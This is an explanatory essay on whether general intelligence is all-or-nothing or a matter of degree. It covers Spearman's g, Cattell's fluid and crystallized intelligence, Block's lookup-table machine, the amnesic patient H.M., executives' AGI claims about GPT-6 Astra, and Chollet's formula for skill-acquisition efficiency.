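# Is General Intelligence All-or-Nothing or a Matter of Degree, and How Does It Differ from Skill and Knowledge?

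## What "general intelligence" and "all or nothing" mean

General intelligence is the ability to handle, or learn to handle, problems across a very wide range of domains. Most researchers agree that people have it and a chess program does not, but they agree on little else. Some hold that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, others that it comes in degrees, and a few that nothing has it, including people. The question is older than the present AI industry, but the industry has drawn more attention to it. Several companies have said they aim to build a machine with general intelligence, and some executives now say that one exists.

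On 3 September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model named GPT-6 Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, on artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI system that has general intelligence, usually judged against humans): "For me personally, I do think we're there." Taken alone, the remark treats AGI as a threshold. But Brockman also told reporters that AGI had come in bits and pieces, not in the one big moment he had originally predicted (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he called AGI "this blurry thing". He recalled that OpenAI had at first expected AGI to arrive at a moment everyone would recognise, and said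 "it hasn't played out like that at all". Earlier in the year he had described progress towards AGI as a percentage, putting himself at "basically 70 to 80% there", according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was less hesitant and wrote that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. The academics who spoke to the Australian magazine Information Age for *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* had different doubts. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected that high test scores, which Astra had, cannot show that a system has "crossed into a fundamentally different category of intelligence".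 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said before the launch that his colleagues talk more about a "continuous ramp" than about a yes or a no.

Walsh asks how much of human ability a machine must match. Johnson asks what could show that a machine had entered a new category, and Altman sees little point in looking for the boundary of such a category. They partly disagree about Astra, but much of the disagreement arises because "general intelligence" and "binary" each have several meanings.

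### General intelligence in psychology

Psychologists were the first to use the term "general intelligence", and their use of it began with a pattern in test results. According to *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable*, the English psychologist Charles Spearman examined children's school grades early in the twentieth century and found that children who did well on one kind of mental task tended to do well on others. People who score above average on verbal reasoning also tend to score above average on numerical reasoning, and the same holds for almost any pair of mental tests. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* (Schmank, Goring and colleagues, 2019) calls it one of the most replicated findings in psychology.

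Spearman explained the pattern by dividing every score into two parts. In the simplest version, with scores put on a common scale:

score of person *i* on test *j* = *a*ⱼ × *g*ᵢ + *s*ᵢⱼ

Here *g*ᵢ is the person's standing on one general factor, *a*ⱼ (the test's "loading") measures how strongly the test depends on that factor, and *s*ᵢⱼ is the part of the score specific to this person on this test. If the specific parts are uncorrelated with each other and with *g*, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 correlate at 0.56. The g factor is the statistical factor that accounts for the positive correlations between people's scores on different tests. It typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in intelligence tests, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. If all the tests had the same loading,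 that loading would be between about 0.63 and 0.77. Later models add a layer of broader abilities between the individual tests and *g*. The best known are fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems that stored knowledge doesn't answer, and crystallized intelligence, which rests on knowledge and skills acquired earlier.

The correlations between tests could arise without a single ability that drives every kind of thinking. As Schmank and colleagues put it, *g* follows mathematically from the positive manifold but is not a necessary explanation of it. A rival account, the sampling model, which *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* traces to work by Thomson in 1916, attributes the correlations to basic processes that any two tests share. Suppose there are ten independent mental processes and every test draws on six of them in equal measure. Any two tests must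 then have at least two processes in common, which gives a correlation of at least 0.33, even if no process is used in every test. Factor analysis of such tests would still produce a *g*. According to Process Overlap Theory, a recent descendant of this idea, there is no general cognitive ability, and *g* is a consequence of the correlations rather than their cause. Two of the theory's proponents, Kovacs and Conway, co-wrote the Hungarian study. Psychologists have not settled the matter.

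Even if *g* had a single cause, it would describe how people in a population differ, not a part of any one mind. If everybody scored exactly the same, there would be no correlations to analyse and *g* would vanish, though nobody would be less intelligent as a result. *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* (Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues, 2020) directly compared differences between people with day-to-day variation within each person. In the study, 101 adults aged 20 to 31 worked through nine tasks of perceptual speed, memory for lists and objects, and working memory on about 100 days over six months. The data showed whether each person, on days when they did better than usual at one task, also did better at the rest. The general factor was much less prominent within persons than between them, and the pattern varied from one person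 to the next. The two levels can differ because some causes vary at only one of them. Genetic variants differ between people but stay fixed within each person, while the weather changes from day to day but may affect everyone in a town alike.

This does not rule out a common mechanism, since a capacity that stays constant within a person would not show up in that person's day-to-day variation. But it does mean that we cannot infer how a mind is organised from differences between minds. *g* is also of limited help in deciding whether general intelligence is all or nothing. It is defined as a matter of degree because its purpose is to rank people. But the people it ranks might all share some ability that a creature either has or lacks, and differ only in how fast and how reliably they use it.

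### General intelligence in AI

AI researchers use the term to distinguish general systems from narrow ones, which do one job or a few related ones. A chess engine that beats the world champion cannot draft a letter or learn to draft one. By 2000 people were calling spam filters "artificial intelligence", and a group of researchers who wanted to return to the field's original ambition looked for another name. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence", and the group adopted it in 2002. It turned out that the physicist Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in 1997. This history comes from *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an essay on the Chinese technology site Huxiu.

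In this use, general intelligence is a property of a single system. A single machine has no *g*, because *g* is computed across a population, but we can still ask how many kinds of problem the machine can handle. Generality is how widely or evenly a system's ability extends across tasks, which is separate from how well it does any one of them. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, illustrates the difference with the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, concludes that AGI came years ago, when machines began to have language, because what people can ask of such a machine is open-ended.

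Many current definitions mix the two dimensions. OpenAI's charter refers to "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which sets both a level (better than humans) and a breadth (most such work). The company has also used "generally smarter than humans", and Johnson replied in Information Age by asking which humans, smarter at what, and with what tools. A calculator-like system could raise its level indefinitely without becoming more general. Anyone arguing about whether generality is all or nothing therefore has to leave level out, or at least say when they are bringing it in.

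### Four claims that "binary" can express

The claim that general intelligence is binary might mean that having it differs in kind from lacking it, with no intermediate cases. Being prime is binary in this sense, since every whole number above 1 is either prime or not. The number 91 looks prime but is 7 times 13, and looking prime does not make it nearly prime. No number becomes prime gradually, on a particular date, or by anyone's decision.

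Or the claim might be that there is a threshold, a point on a continuous scale at which behaviour changes. Water at sea level boils at about 100 °C. Water at 95 degrees is closer to boiling than water at 20, so "nearly there" makes sense here, unlike with primes. The change at the boiling point is real regardless of what we call it, though it can be slow, as when a large pot is heated on a low flame. A threshold also doesn't prove a difference in kind. At pressures above roughly 218 atmospheres, water changes gradually from liquid-like to vapour-like without ever boiling.

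A third meaning of "all or nothing" is that general intelligence arrives suddenly. Something that comes in degrees can still change suddenly. A lamp can reach full brightness at once with a switch or over a minute with a dimmer, but brightness comes in degrees either way, and no particular level has to be special. An AI system might go overnight from a little general intelligence to a great deal of it, and general intelligence would still be a matter of degree.

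Finally, "binary" can refer to a cut-off set by convention, such as the age of majority. Many countries set it at eighteen but could have chosen twenty-one, and a person's legal status changes on that birthday without any sudden change in judgement. Such cut-offs can matter a great deal. AGI was once a contractual trigger in the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, as Siegler mentions in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, so somebody would have had to decide whether it had been reached, even if there was no natural dividing line. Ben Goertzel, a researcher who helped promote the term AGI, told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point", which would make any definition that relies on it a convention too. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the writer Ethan Mollick picks a definition for the occasion (as good as most human experts at most intellectual computer work) and then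 judges a new model from the company Anthropic to be "almost" AGI. A model can be "almost" AGI in this sense because the definition sets a cut-off on a scale.

Once these claims are separated, Brockman's remarks are less contradictory than they sound. He says that AGI came in bits and pieces, so he no longer claims that it arrived suddenly. By "we're there" he means that Astra is past some threshold or cut-off, which it could have reached slowly. His "70 to 80%" does not commit him to degrees of general intelligence, because making progress towards something is different from having part of it. A bridge that is 80 per cent built, for example, carries no traffic to the other side. Johnson's objection is about a difference in kind, so Brockman's remarks about timing don't address it.

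Things that share an all-or-nothing property can still differ in other ways. The standard example is Turing-completeness. A computer is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory. A home computer from 1982 with enough added storage meets this condition as fully as a modern data centre does, although it would need longer than recorded history to finish a calculation that takes the data centre a minute. Similarly, someone who thinks general intelligence is all or nothing can agree that one person is quicker than another, remembers more and knows more, so differences in IQ don't refute the view. This makes test scores harder to use as evidence on either side, since a system may fail a test because it lacks general intelligence or only because it is slow, forgetful or ignorant.

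### The three positions

People who call general intelligence binary, such as the AI-safety researcher Thane Ruthenis, mostly mean a difference in kind. In their view, a system either has the ability that makes every domain accessible or has only a collection of narrower abilities, however large. They attribute the remaining differences between minds to speed, memory and knowledge.

People who think general intelligence is graded hold that systems can cover more or fewer domains and learn new ones more or less readily. François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC series of tests, is among them and describes general intelligence as a spectrum. People who hold this view can also accept thresholds and conventional cut-offs, since both require a scale.

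Those who deny that general intelligence exists, most famously the AI scientist Yann LeCun, think human intelligence is specialised too, though humans have more trouble seeing this in themselves. If they are right, people have no general intelligence for a machine to match, and we can only compare one specialised system with another.

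## How intelligence differs from skill and from knowledge

Most of the evidence in arguments about whether general intelligence is all-or-nothing concerns skill or knowledge. For example, a model that passes a bar exam or beats a grandmaster has demonstrated a skill. What this implies about its intelligence depends on how intelligence, skill and knowledge are related.

Skill is how well a system performs a specific task, such as typing, welding or playing chess. Knowledge is information that a system already holds and can use, whether it learned the information or its makers built it in. A library does not have knowledge in this sense, because it cannot use the information it holds. Intelligence is the ability to solve problems that a system's existing skill and knowledge are not enough to solve on their own, either by working out an answer on the spot or by acquiring the skill or knowledge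 needed.

Intelligence, skill and knowledge can each occur with little of the others. A pocket calculator is skilled at arithmetic but can't learn anything. Someone who has read every book on swimming but never entered the water has knowledge, but may well be unable to swim. A clever woman who has just moved to a country whose language she doesn't speak may struggle for a week to buy a bus ticket, though she is no less intelligent than before. The separation is not complete, since even she knows what a bus is, and every intelligent being that we know of has some knowledge.

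How far skill can exist without knowledge is disputed. Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, argue that anyone with a skill must at least know what to do to begin. An archer, for example, knows that she can start by fitting an arrow to the bow. She need not be able to put this into words. A punch-drunk boxer who can explain how to fight a left-hander only by swinging his fists and saying "this is how" still knows how to do it. Stanley and Krakauer also follow Aristotle in treating the ability to make mistakes on purpose as a mark of skill, as when a clown trips at just the right moment. By this standard, the calculator has no skill. The looser definition above lets us compare people and machines on the same task, but under it, calling a machine "skilled" means only that its output is good.

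### Fluid and crystallized intelligence

Psychologists similarly separate fluid from crystallized intelligence, a distinction Raymond Cattell proposed in 1943. A typical fluid test shows a grid of shapes with one missing, and the test-taker has to find the rule that determines the missing shape. Crystallized tests ask for the meanings of words or for general information. People can often solve the grid by thinking harder, but they can't work out what "hegira" means that way if they have never learned it.

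Cattell defined fluid ability as a general ability to perceive relations between any items, new or old. He described crystallized ability as habits of discrimination in a particular field, which a person first forms by using fluid ability but can later exercise without fresh insight. For example, a child may discover by laying out counters that three fours equal four threes, which an adult knows without working it out. *Hebb and Cattell* (Brown, 2016) reproduces a 1941 letter in which Cattell compared crystallized ability to "a dead coral formation" whose outline shows how far the living process once reached.

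This became known as the investment theory, because people invest fluid ability in learning and so gain knowledge and skills. The theory explains why the two kinds of score are correlated, since quicker learners end up knowing more when opportunities are equal. It also explains why the scores diverge when opportunities are unequal, and in old age. Cattell thought that fluid ability rises until adolescence and then slowly declines, while crystallized abilities persist at a level that the remaining fluid ability could no longer rebuild. An elderly lawyer may thus easily handle a kind of contract that she would now have great trouble learning from scratch. Later researchers have generally placed the peak of fluid ability in early adulthood and found that vocabulary still grows in middle age, but they have kept the outline of Cattell's account.

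Brown argues from the correspondence that the core of the theory came from Donald Hebb, who presented an "intelligence A" and an "intelligence B" at a 1941 meeting where Cattell also spoke. Cattell's 1943 paper credited Hebb with independently stating two-thirds of the theory, and Cattell later maintained that the two men had reached the same position separately. Hebb developed the idea from cases of brain injury. One patient, R.M., had part of his right temporal lobe surgically removed and afterward scored well above average on language tests but below average on most nonverbal tests, one of which he failed completely. Hebb wrote that for such patients it was "meaningless to speak of 'intelligence' as an entity which is present or absent". He allowed that a single level might be a useful notion for healthy people, whose abilities mature together, so his remark does not refute the all-or-nothing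 view, though it counts against using one test to settle the question.

Hebb distinguished the capacity to develop new patterns of response from the working of patterns already developed, which is almost exactly the distinction between intelligence and skill. He also insisted that he was not contrasting intelligence with knowledge. According to Ghisletta and Lecerf's *Crystallized and Fluid Intelligence*, the evidence for fluid and crystallized intelligence comes largely from factor analysis and studies of development, with further support from school achievement and biology. As with *g*, factor analysis can't show that each person has two separate mechanisms.

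### Why skill means more in a person than in a machine

We can reasonably conclude that a stranger who plays excellent chess is intelligent, but Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, explains why we can't conclude the same about a chess program. "No one is born knowing chess," he writes, or with a predisposition specifically for it. The stranger had to learn the game within part of a lifetime, using an ability that she could have applied to many other things. The makers of a traditional chess program worked out how to search through moves and judge positions, and the program carries out their solution. Chollet calls their work the process of intelligence and the program an artifact of that process. We easily confuse the two because in a human player both are in the same head.

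The confusion between skill and intelligence underlies an old complaint in AI that critics move the goalposts. The writer Pamela McCorduck observed that whenever somebody got a computer to play good checkers or solve a simple problem, critics replied "that's not thinking". According to Chollet, the critics had a point. People had assumed that a machine would need intelligence to play chess because humans do, and that assumption turned out to be false.

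Some later programs have learned chess by playing millions of games against themselves, with no human strategy to copy. Their makers did not build in the skill, but Chollet's argument still applies, because he thinks experimenters can give a system skill through either built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. A human master needs far fewer games. Chollet concludes that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence by itself, unless the task is to acquire new skills over a broad range. He has proposed a formula for scoring how efficiently a system does this.

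This argument is easy to overstate, because a machine's intelligence doesn't belong to the engineers just because they designed the machine. If they give it general means of learning and solving problems, what it then works out is its own achievement, just as a daughter's ideas are hers and not her parents'. A person's skill is also not always good evidence of intelligence. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a man, Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once, going first against one and second against the other, and simply copies each one's moves against the other. He looks like a genius, but he got the trick from a comic book. We treat people's skill as evidence of intelligence because we know how they usually acquire it, and we should stop doing so when we learn that someone acquired it in another way. Even in the usual case, skill is evidence of the intelligence a person had while learning,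 so the elderly lawyer's command of contracts is better evidence of her intelligence at thirty than of her intelligence now.

### A machine with every answer stored

Jones comes from Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, in which he tries to separate performance from intelligence completely. The number of conversations that two parties could type in an hour is enormous but finite. Block imagines a team of programmers who pick out the ones in which one party's remarks are always sensible, perhaps by deciding what his Aunt Bertha would say at each point, and record them on tape. An interrogator then types a sentence. The machine finds the recorded conversations that open with it, chooses one at random and types its second sentence. The interrogator answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on until the hour is up.

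Block's imagined machine would reply sensibly to whatever anyone typed, but he says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it, so no range of good behaviour is enough on its own. By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than somebody else, so his question is closer to whether intelligence is all-or-nothing than to anything an IQ test measures.

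The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block does the sum himself. He takes an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, supposes arbitrarily that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows a hundred such sentences to the hour:

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations

This is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that he is attacking the definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, and that a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition. He is right about that, but the size of the number also means that no real system can have stored a reply to everything. A real system that copes with a wide range of unforeseen remarks must therefore be doing more than looking answers up, even if what it does is not very impressive.

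A defender of the definition could therefore add a condition that the system must respond sensibly without its search growing exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block replies that this concedes his point, because the condition concerns the inner process as well as the behaviour. He also suspects that human brains only postpone the exponential growth for long enough, in which case a strict version of the condition might exclude us. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Ben-Yami agrees with Block that the machine lacks intelligence, but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this, not its inner process.

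The machine also shows that watching for learning is an unreliable way to detect intelligence. Suppose the interrogator spends twenty minutes explaining a card game she has just invented and then asks for a move. In some of the recorded conversations, Aunt Bertha hears those rules and plays sensibly, so the machine will appear to have learned the game. It has learned nothing, because its makers had provided for every possible lesson. An observer can discover this only by finding out what the machine held before the lesson, so a definition of intelligence as learning has to take account of the learner's starting point. By the definitions given earlier, the machine has superb conversational skill and a vast store of information but no intelligence, because it relies on stored answers to every problem that anyone can pose within the hour and cannot respond to anything after that.

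### A gifted child without schooling

A very bright child who has never been to school is in the opposite position. She can't read or do long division, but she picks up a new card game in one round and soon beats the adults who taught her. She is highly intelligent by the definitions above, but her intelligence is hard to measure because most tests assume something that children learn at school.

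Cattell and his colleagues set out the difficulty as an equation, which Brown quotes. They treated a person's performance *P* on an intelligence test as a sum:

*P* = *G* + *dG* + *c* + *t* + *f* + *fv* + *e* + *K*

*G* is inborn general ability, and *dG* is what the environment has done to develop it. Familiarity with the culture of the test is *c*, and familiarity with tests in general is *t*. Passing fluctuations in ability and in motivation are *f* and *fv*, chance error is *e*, and *K* covers special abilities. Two children can reach the same *P* in quite different ways.

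An unschooled child loses marks because of *c* and *t*, neither of which is intelligence. Cattell tried to remove their influence with a wordless test that used worked examples to explain each task. He and his colleagues then compared American-born and immigrant children on four tests, and found that an existing one, the Arthur Performance Test, was less affected by culture than Cattell's own.

However, better tests can't remove *dG*. Schooling may strengthen the ability itself, for instance through years of practice at holding an abstract problem in mind. If so, the child has less of the ability than she would have had with lessons, and even a perfectly fair test would show this. Intelligence can therefore depend on what a person has had the chance to learn, even though it differs from knowledge.

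### H.M., who could reason but not remember

The most awkward case for these definitions is a real patient known as H.M., who had severe epilepsy. In September 1953 a surgeon removed the inner part of both his temporal lobes. *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) reports that nineteen months later he gave the date as March 1953. He also denied that anyone had spoken to him, though he had been talking to a doctor just before he came into the examining room. His memory quotient was 67, on a scale where the average is 100. But his IQ was 112, compared with 104 before the operation, and he showed no deficit in abstract thinking or reasoning on an extensive set of tests. Another patient in the paper, a doctor with an IQ of 122, drew a dog and an elephant and half an hour later did not recognise the drawings as his own.

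H.M.'s IQ was still 112 when he was over seventy, according to *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I*. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* (Duff, Covington and colleagues, 2020) describes an attempt by Gabrieli and colleagues to teach him eight rare words, including "quotidian" and "manumit". Healthy volunteers needed about seven trials on average. H.M. had learned none of the words after twenty trials, and the experimenters estimated that he would have needed 335.

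If intelligence is the ability to learn things lastingly, H.M. had lost most of it, and the tests on which he scored an IQ of 112 were measuring something else. He could still learn a little. Over three days he got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, though each day he had no memory of having done it before. He also picked up a few facts about people who became famous after his operation, although he might recognise a name as famous and not know whether it belonged to a man or a woman. But what he could still learn was too slight to account for an above-average IQ. Stanley and Krakauer do not count the mirror drawing as a skill, because in their view H.M. gained precision of movement, whereas becoming skilled also means building up knowledge of which action to choose.

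A better reply is that many IQ test questions draw on what a person learned long ago. Like the coral in Cattell's letter, H.M.'s vocabulary survived the loss of the process that had built it. This old knowledge may have been less intact than it seemed. Duff and colleagues report that patients with similar damage can name ordinary objects on standard tests but list only about half as many features of a word like "shirt" as other people do. Stored knowledge also cannot be the whole explanation, because H.M.'s reasoning was sound too. He could work out a problem as long as he kept his attention on it, but he forgot both the problem and his solution once he turned to something else.

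A person can develop an ordinary intellect with very little memory for events. Duff and colleagues describe three young people with damage to the hippocampus, a structure in the temporal lobe that is vital for forming memories. One had the damage from birth, and the others from ages four and nine. All three had severe trouble remembering events, but they attended ordinary schools and acquired low-average to average language and factual knowledge. *Refining understanding of working memory buffers through the construct of binding* reports that K.A., a man whose memory had been poor since childhood, had an IQ of 97 and a memory quotient of 53. These cases do not show that anyone has developed an ordinary intellect without lasting learning of any kind, because these people did learn facts, often through much repetition. *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia* describes an experiment in which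 four such patients watched short videos six times and then came close to healthy volunteers on multiple-choice questions about them.

H.M. counts as intelligent on the definition given earlier, which requires the ability to solve new problems but not to remember the solutions. But many domains take more than one sitting to master, and a person who has to start afresh each time cannot master them. *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* includes a doctoral student whose memory failed after an illness. He had to abandon his degree, although his verbal IQ was 116. An IQ test takes only an hour or two, so it could hardly have detected what he had lost. General intelligence includes learning to handle new domains, so whether H.M. had it depends on whether that learning has to last. If it does, he lacked general intelligence, even though he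 could hold a conversation and reason as well as most people.

### Could intelligence consist mostly of knowledge?

Many researchers have thought that intelligence involves much less beyond skill and knowledge than the discussion so far suggests. Chollet recalls that early AI researchers widely expected to solve the problem of intelligence by encoding human skills as rules and storing human knowledge in databases. Until the mid-1980s, AI textbooks often did not mention learning at all.

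The best-known evidence on their side comes from chess, where skill depends heavily on stored patterns. In 1973 the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed positions from real games to a master, a good club player and a beginner for five seconds at a time, and asked them to rebuild each position from memory. With about twenty-five pieces on the board, the master placed around sixteen correctly at the first attempt, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master did no better than the beginner. His advantage came from knowing a great many configurations that occur in real games (tens of thousands, by Simon's estimates), which let him see the board as a handful of familiar groups, rather than from an exceptional memory. The study tested only three players, and later studies found that masters keep a small advantage even on random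 boards, but the main result has held up well.

In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum argued that an AI system performs at a high level mainly because of the specific knowledge it can use, and that clever general methods of reasoning add comparatively little. A physician with modest powers of deduction will diagnose a fever better than a brilliant logician who has never studied medicine. They also argued that learning takes place at the edge of what one already knows, so a system that knows little can learn little. This second argument is the more serious challenge, because it applies to intelligence as defined above. If the ability to acquire knowledge consists largely of knowledge, we cannot treat the two as separate.

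Research on amnesia gives this last point some support. Duff and colleagues had four patients describe abstract figures to a partner, who had to arrange matching cards without seeing the patient's. The patients invented names such as "siesta man" for the figures, and their speed at the task improved at the same rate as healthy people's. They retained some of this learning six months later. The patients learned little when their partners chose the names. The researchers' interpretation was that the patients' own names drew on meanings they already had, while their partners' names seemed arbitrary. The same patients could thus learn at a normal rate or hardly at all, depending on whether the new material connected with what they already knew.

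The chess result is weaker support for the knowledge view than it first appears. It shows that a master's skill consists of stored patterns, but it doesn't explain how he learned them, and many people play for decades without doing so. The failure on random boards also shows how little the skill transfers. If a master's intelligence consisted only of his chess patterns, he would show no intelligence away from the board.

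From 1984 Lenat led Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. He expected that a system that knew enough would begin to learn for itself. Decades of work produced a very large store of knowledge, but no machine widely regarded as having general intelligence. This doesn't refute the theory, because the store may still have been too small or of the wrong kind. But it does suggest that a system also needs some way to apply what it knows to cases nobody foresaw, and to recognize when it doesn't know enough. Adding more facts of the same sort won't necessarily provide either ability.

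Intelligence can still be distinguished from skill and knowledge, but less sharply than a contrast between pure intelligence and inert facts suggests. What a system can do now differs from what it could learn to do, and we can't infer either from the other without knowing how the system reached its current state. Knowledge affects both. This matters for the all-or-nothing question because knowledge clearly comes in degrees. If the ability to learn grows with each addition to knowledge, that ability seems to come in degrees too. Those who think general intelligence is all or nothing will attribute the growth to speed, as they do other differences between minds, but they then have to explain what the underlying power is and why a system couldn't have only part of it.

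## Intelligence defined as efficiency in acquiring skills

A company can make a machine better at a task without making it any better at learning. Suppose a program that identifies garden birds keeps confusing two kinds of warbler. The staff can add a rule about leg colour or another ten thousand photographs. Either fix removes the errors but leaves the program no better prepared to learn about moths. Chollet objects that developers can "buy" as much skill as they like if they may add built-in knowledge or training data without limit. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests he designed, adds that this hides how well the system itself can generalize. Block's conversation machine is the extreme case, since its programmers stored every answer in advance.

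To measure a system's intelligence, we therefore have to compare its skill with what its makers gave it. In his 2019 paper, Chollet defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account priors, experience and generalization difficulty. He then quantifies each of these terms.

### The quantities in the formula

Chollet separates the system that learns from the program it produces. During training, the system responds to situations, receives feedback and builds a "skill program" for the task. During evaluation, the skill program runs alone and unchanged, and its performance is the system's skill. For someone learning to drive, the lessons are the training, and the habits she takes into the driving test are the skill program.

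He uses algorithmic complexity to measure what a system had to work out for itself. The algorithmic complexity of a string of symbols *s*, written *H*(*s*), is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line program prints them, while a record of a million coin flips almost certainly needs a program about as long as the record itself. *H*(*s* | *r*) is the length of the shortest program that prints *s* when given *r* as input, so it is small when *r* already contains most of the information in *s*. A skill program is also a string of symbols, so we can measure its complexity and how much of it another piece of information contains.

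The scope is the set of tasks on which an evaluator judges the system. For each task *T*, the evaluator chooses a skill threshold θ(*T*), the level of performance that counts as having acquired the skill, and a value ω(*T*), which reflects how much they care about the task. A curriculum *C* is the series of situations and feedback that the system meets in training, and *p*(*C*) is the probability that it will meet that series. Someone who learned to drive only in an empty car park had a different curriculum from someone who learned in the centre of Naples.

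Generalization difficulty is how far the evaluation goes beyond the training. Take the shortest program that performs perfectly in training, and call the shortest program that reaches the threshold in evaluation the solution. Then

*GD* = *H*(solution | training program) / *H*(solution)

*GD* is 0 if the training program already passes the evaluation and close to 1 if it is no help at all. In a city driving test, *GD* is much higher for the car-park driver than for the driver from Naples. Chollet's final formula uses a stricter version with *H*(solution | training program, initial system) as the numerator, so a system gets no credit for generalization that its developers had prepared it for.

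Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains before training starts:

*P* = [*H*(solution) − *H*(solution | initial system)] / *H*(solution)

Experience, *E*, is the relevant information that the system receives during training. At each step, Chollet measures how much the new data would reduce the information the system still needs to produce the solution. He adds up these amounts and divides by *H*(solution) to get *E*. Data that are irrelevant to the task or that the system has already absorbed add nothing to *E*. But data that the system fails to learn from count again when they are repeated, so a very slow learner can have an *E* above 1.

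The whole formula is then

*I* = average over tasks in the scope of { ω(*T*) × θ(*T*) × Σ *p*(*C*) × *GD* / (*P* + *E*) }

where the sum covers only those curricula that bring the system to the threshold. A system scores higher if it reaches demanding thresholds on valued tasks, if it succeeds after many different curricula, and if the evaluation differs greatly from the training. Its score falls as its priors and experience grow. A curriculum after which the system still fails contributes nothing, however little the system had to go on.

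### Equal skill, unequal intelligence

Suppose there is one task and one curriculum, and all the weights are 1. Two systems reach the same skill at a generalization difficulty of 0.5, after an experience of 0.3. The first began with priors of 0.1 and the second with priors of 0.6:

first system: 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.25

second system: 0.5 / (0.6 + 0.3) = 0.56

Nobody who watched only the evaluation could tell the two systems apart, yet the first is more than twice as intelligent by Chollet's measure, because the makers of the second had written over half of the solution into it. Relying on more data to reach the same skill also lowers the score. A third system with priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.9 would score 0.5 / 1.0 = 0.5.

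The example simplifies the formula by giving both systems the same generalization difficulty. In the stricter version, a system that starts with 0.6 of the solution has at most 0.4 left to find, so its *GD* cannot exceed 0.4 and its score cannot exceed 0.4 / 0.9 = 0.44. The first system could still have a *GD* of 0.5, which would widen the gap between their scores.

By this definition intelligence comes in degrees, because an average of ratios can take any value from zero upwards. This follows from how Chollet built the measure, so it is not evidence against the view that general intelligence is all or nothing. People who hold that view accept that some minds learn faster than others. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans, which is a cut-off on the scale rather than a difference in kind.

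The formula also averages scores across tasks, so it can rate two systems equally even if one is more general. A system that scores 2 on one task and 0 on another has the same average as a system that scores 1 on both, although only the second can learn both tasks. How general the measured intelligence is depends mainly on the scope, the set of tasks considered, which someone has to choose beforehand. Chollet chooses tasks that people can learn, partly because he thinks human intelligence is specialized.

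### Difficulties with the definition

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a given job. A working program shows only that the complexity is at most that program's length, since a much shorter one may exist. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, adds that the complexities cannot even be approximated, since no computable function stays within a fixed distance of them. He also shows how strongly the generalization difficulty depends on the programming language used. Suppose the two complexities in the fraction are 1 and 100, which gives a difficulty of 0.01 and means that the task requires hardly any generalization. In a more verbose language that makes every program a million symbols longer, the complexities become 1,000,001 and 1,000,100. The difficulty is then almost 1, which means that the same task requires almost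 nothing but generalization from the same learner.

Gurevich accepts that using a single language with as little as possible built into it would work in principle. He finds the mathematics unconvincing but doesn't think Chollet's approach depends on it. This seems right, because some comparisons need no calculation. If two systems reach the same skill after the same training, but the second began with everything the first had plus a large part of the solution, the first is the more efficient learner. Most pairs of systems can't be compared this easily, so researchers have to use tests instead of the formula. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such tests, including Chollet's ARC puzzles, may end up measuring aptitude for one kind of puzzle.

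Even if complexity were easy to compute, the score would still depend on where we draw the line between a system's built-in knowledge and its built-in ways of learning. Chollet wants to subtract only the knowledge, since good ways of learning are much of what intelligence is, but he concedes that the line is partly subjective. People seem to be born ready to see the world as separate objects, for instance, which we could describe either as a belief about the world or as a method for making sense of it. If we counted half of the second system's priors in the example as ways of learning, its score would rise from 0.56 to 0.83 without any change to the machine.

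Chollet's practical answer is to compare systems that start from similar knowledge. He designed the ARC puzzles to require only what psychologists call core knowledge, which people have at birth or acquire soon after, including basic ideas of objects, agents, number and geometry. This makes it less important to decide which of those ideas are knowledge and which are ways of learning. However, the comparison works only if the machine's makers have not added much more knowledge, and outsiders often cannot check this.

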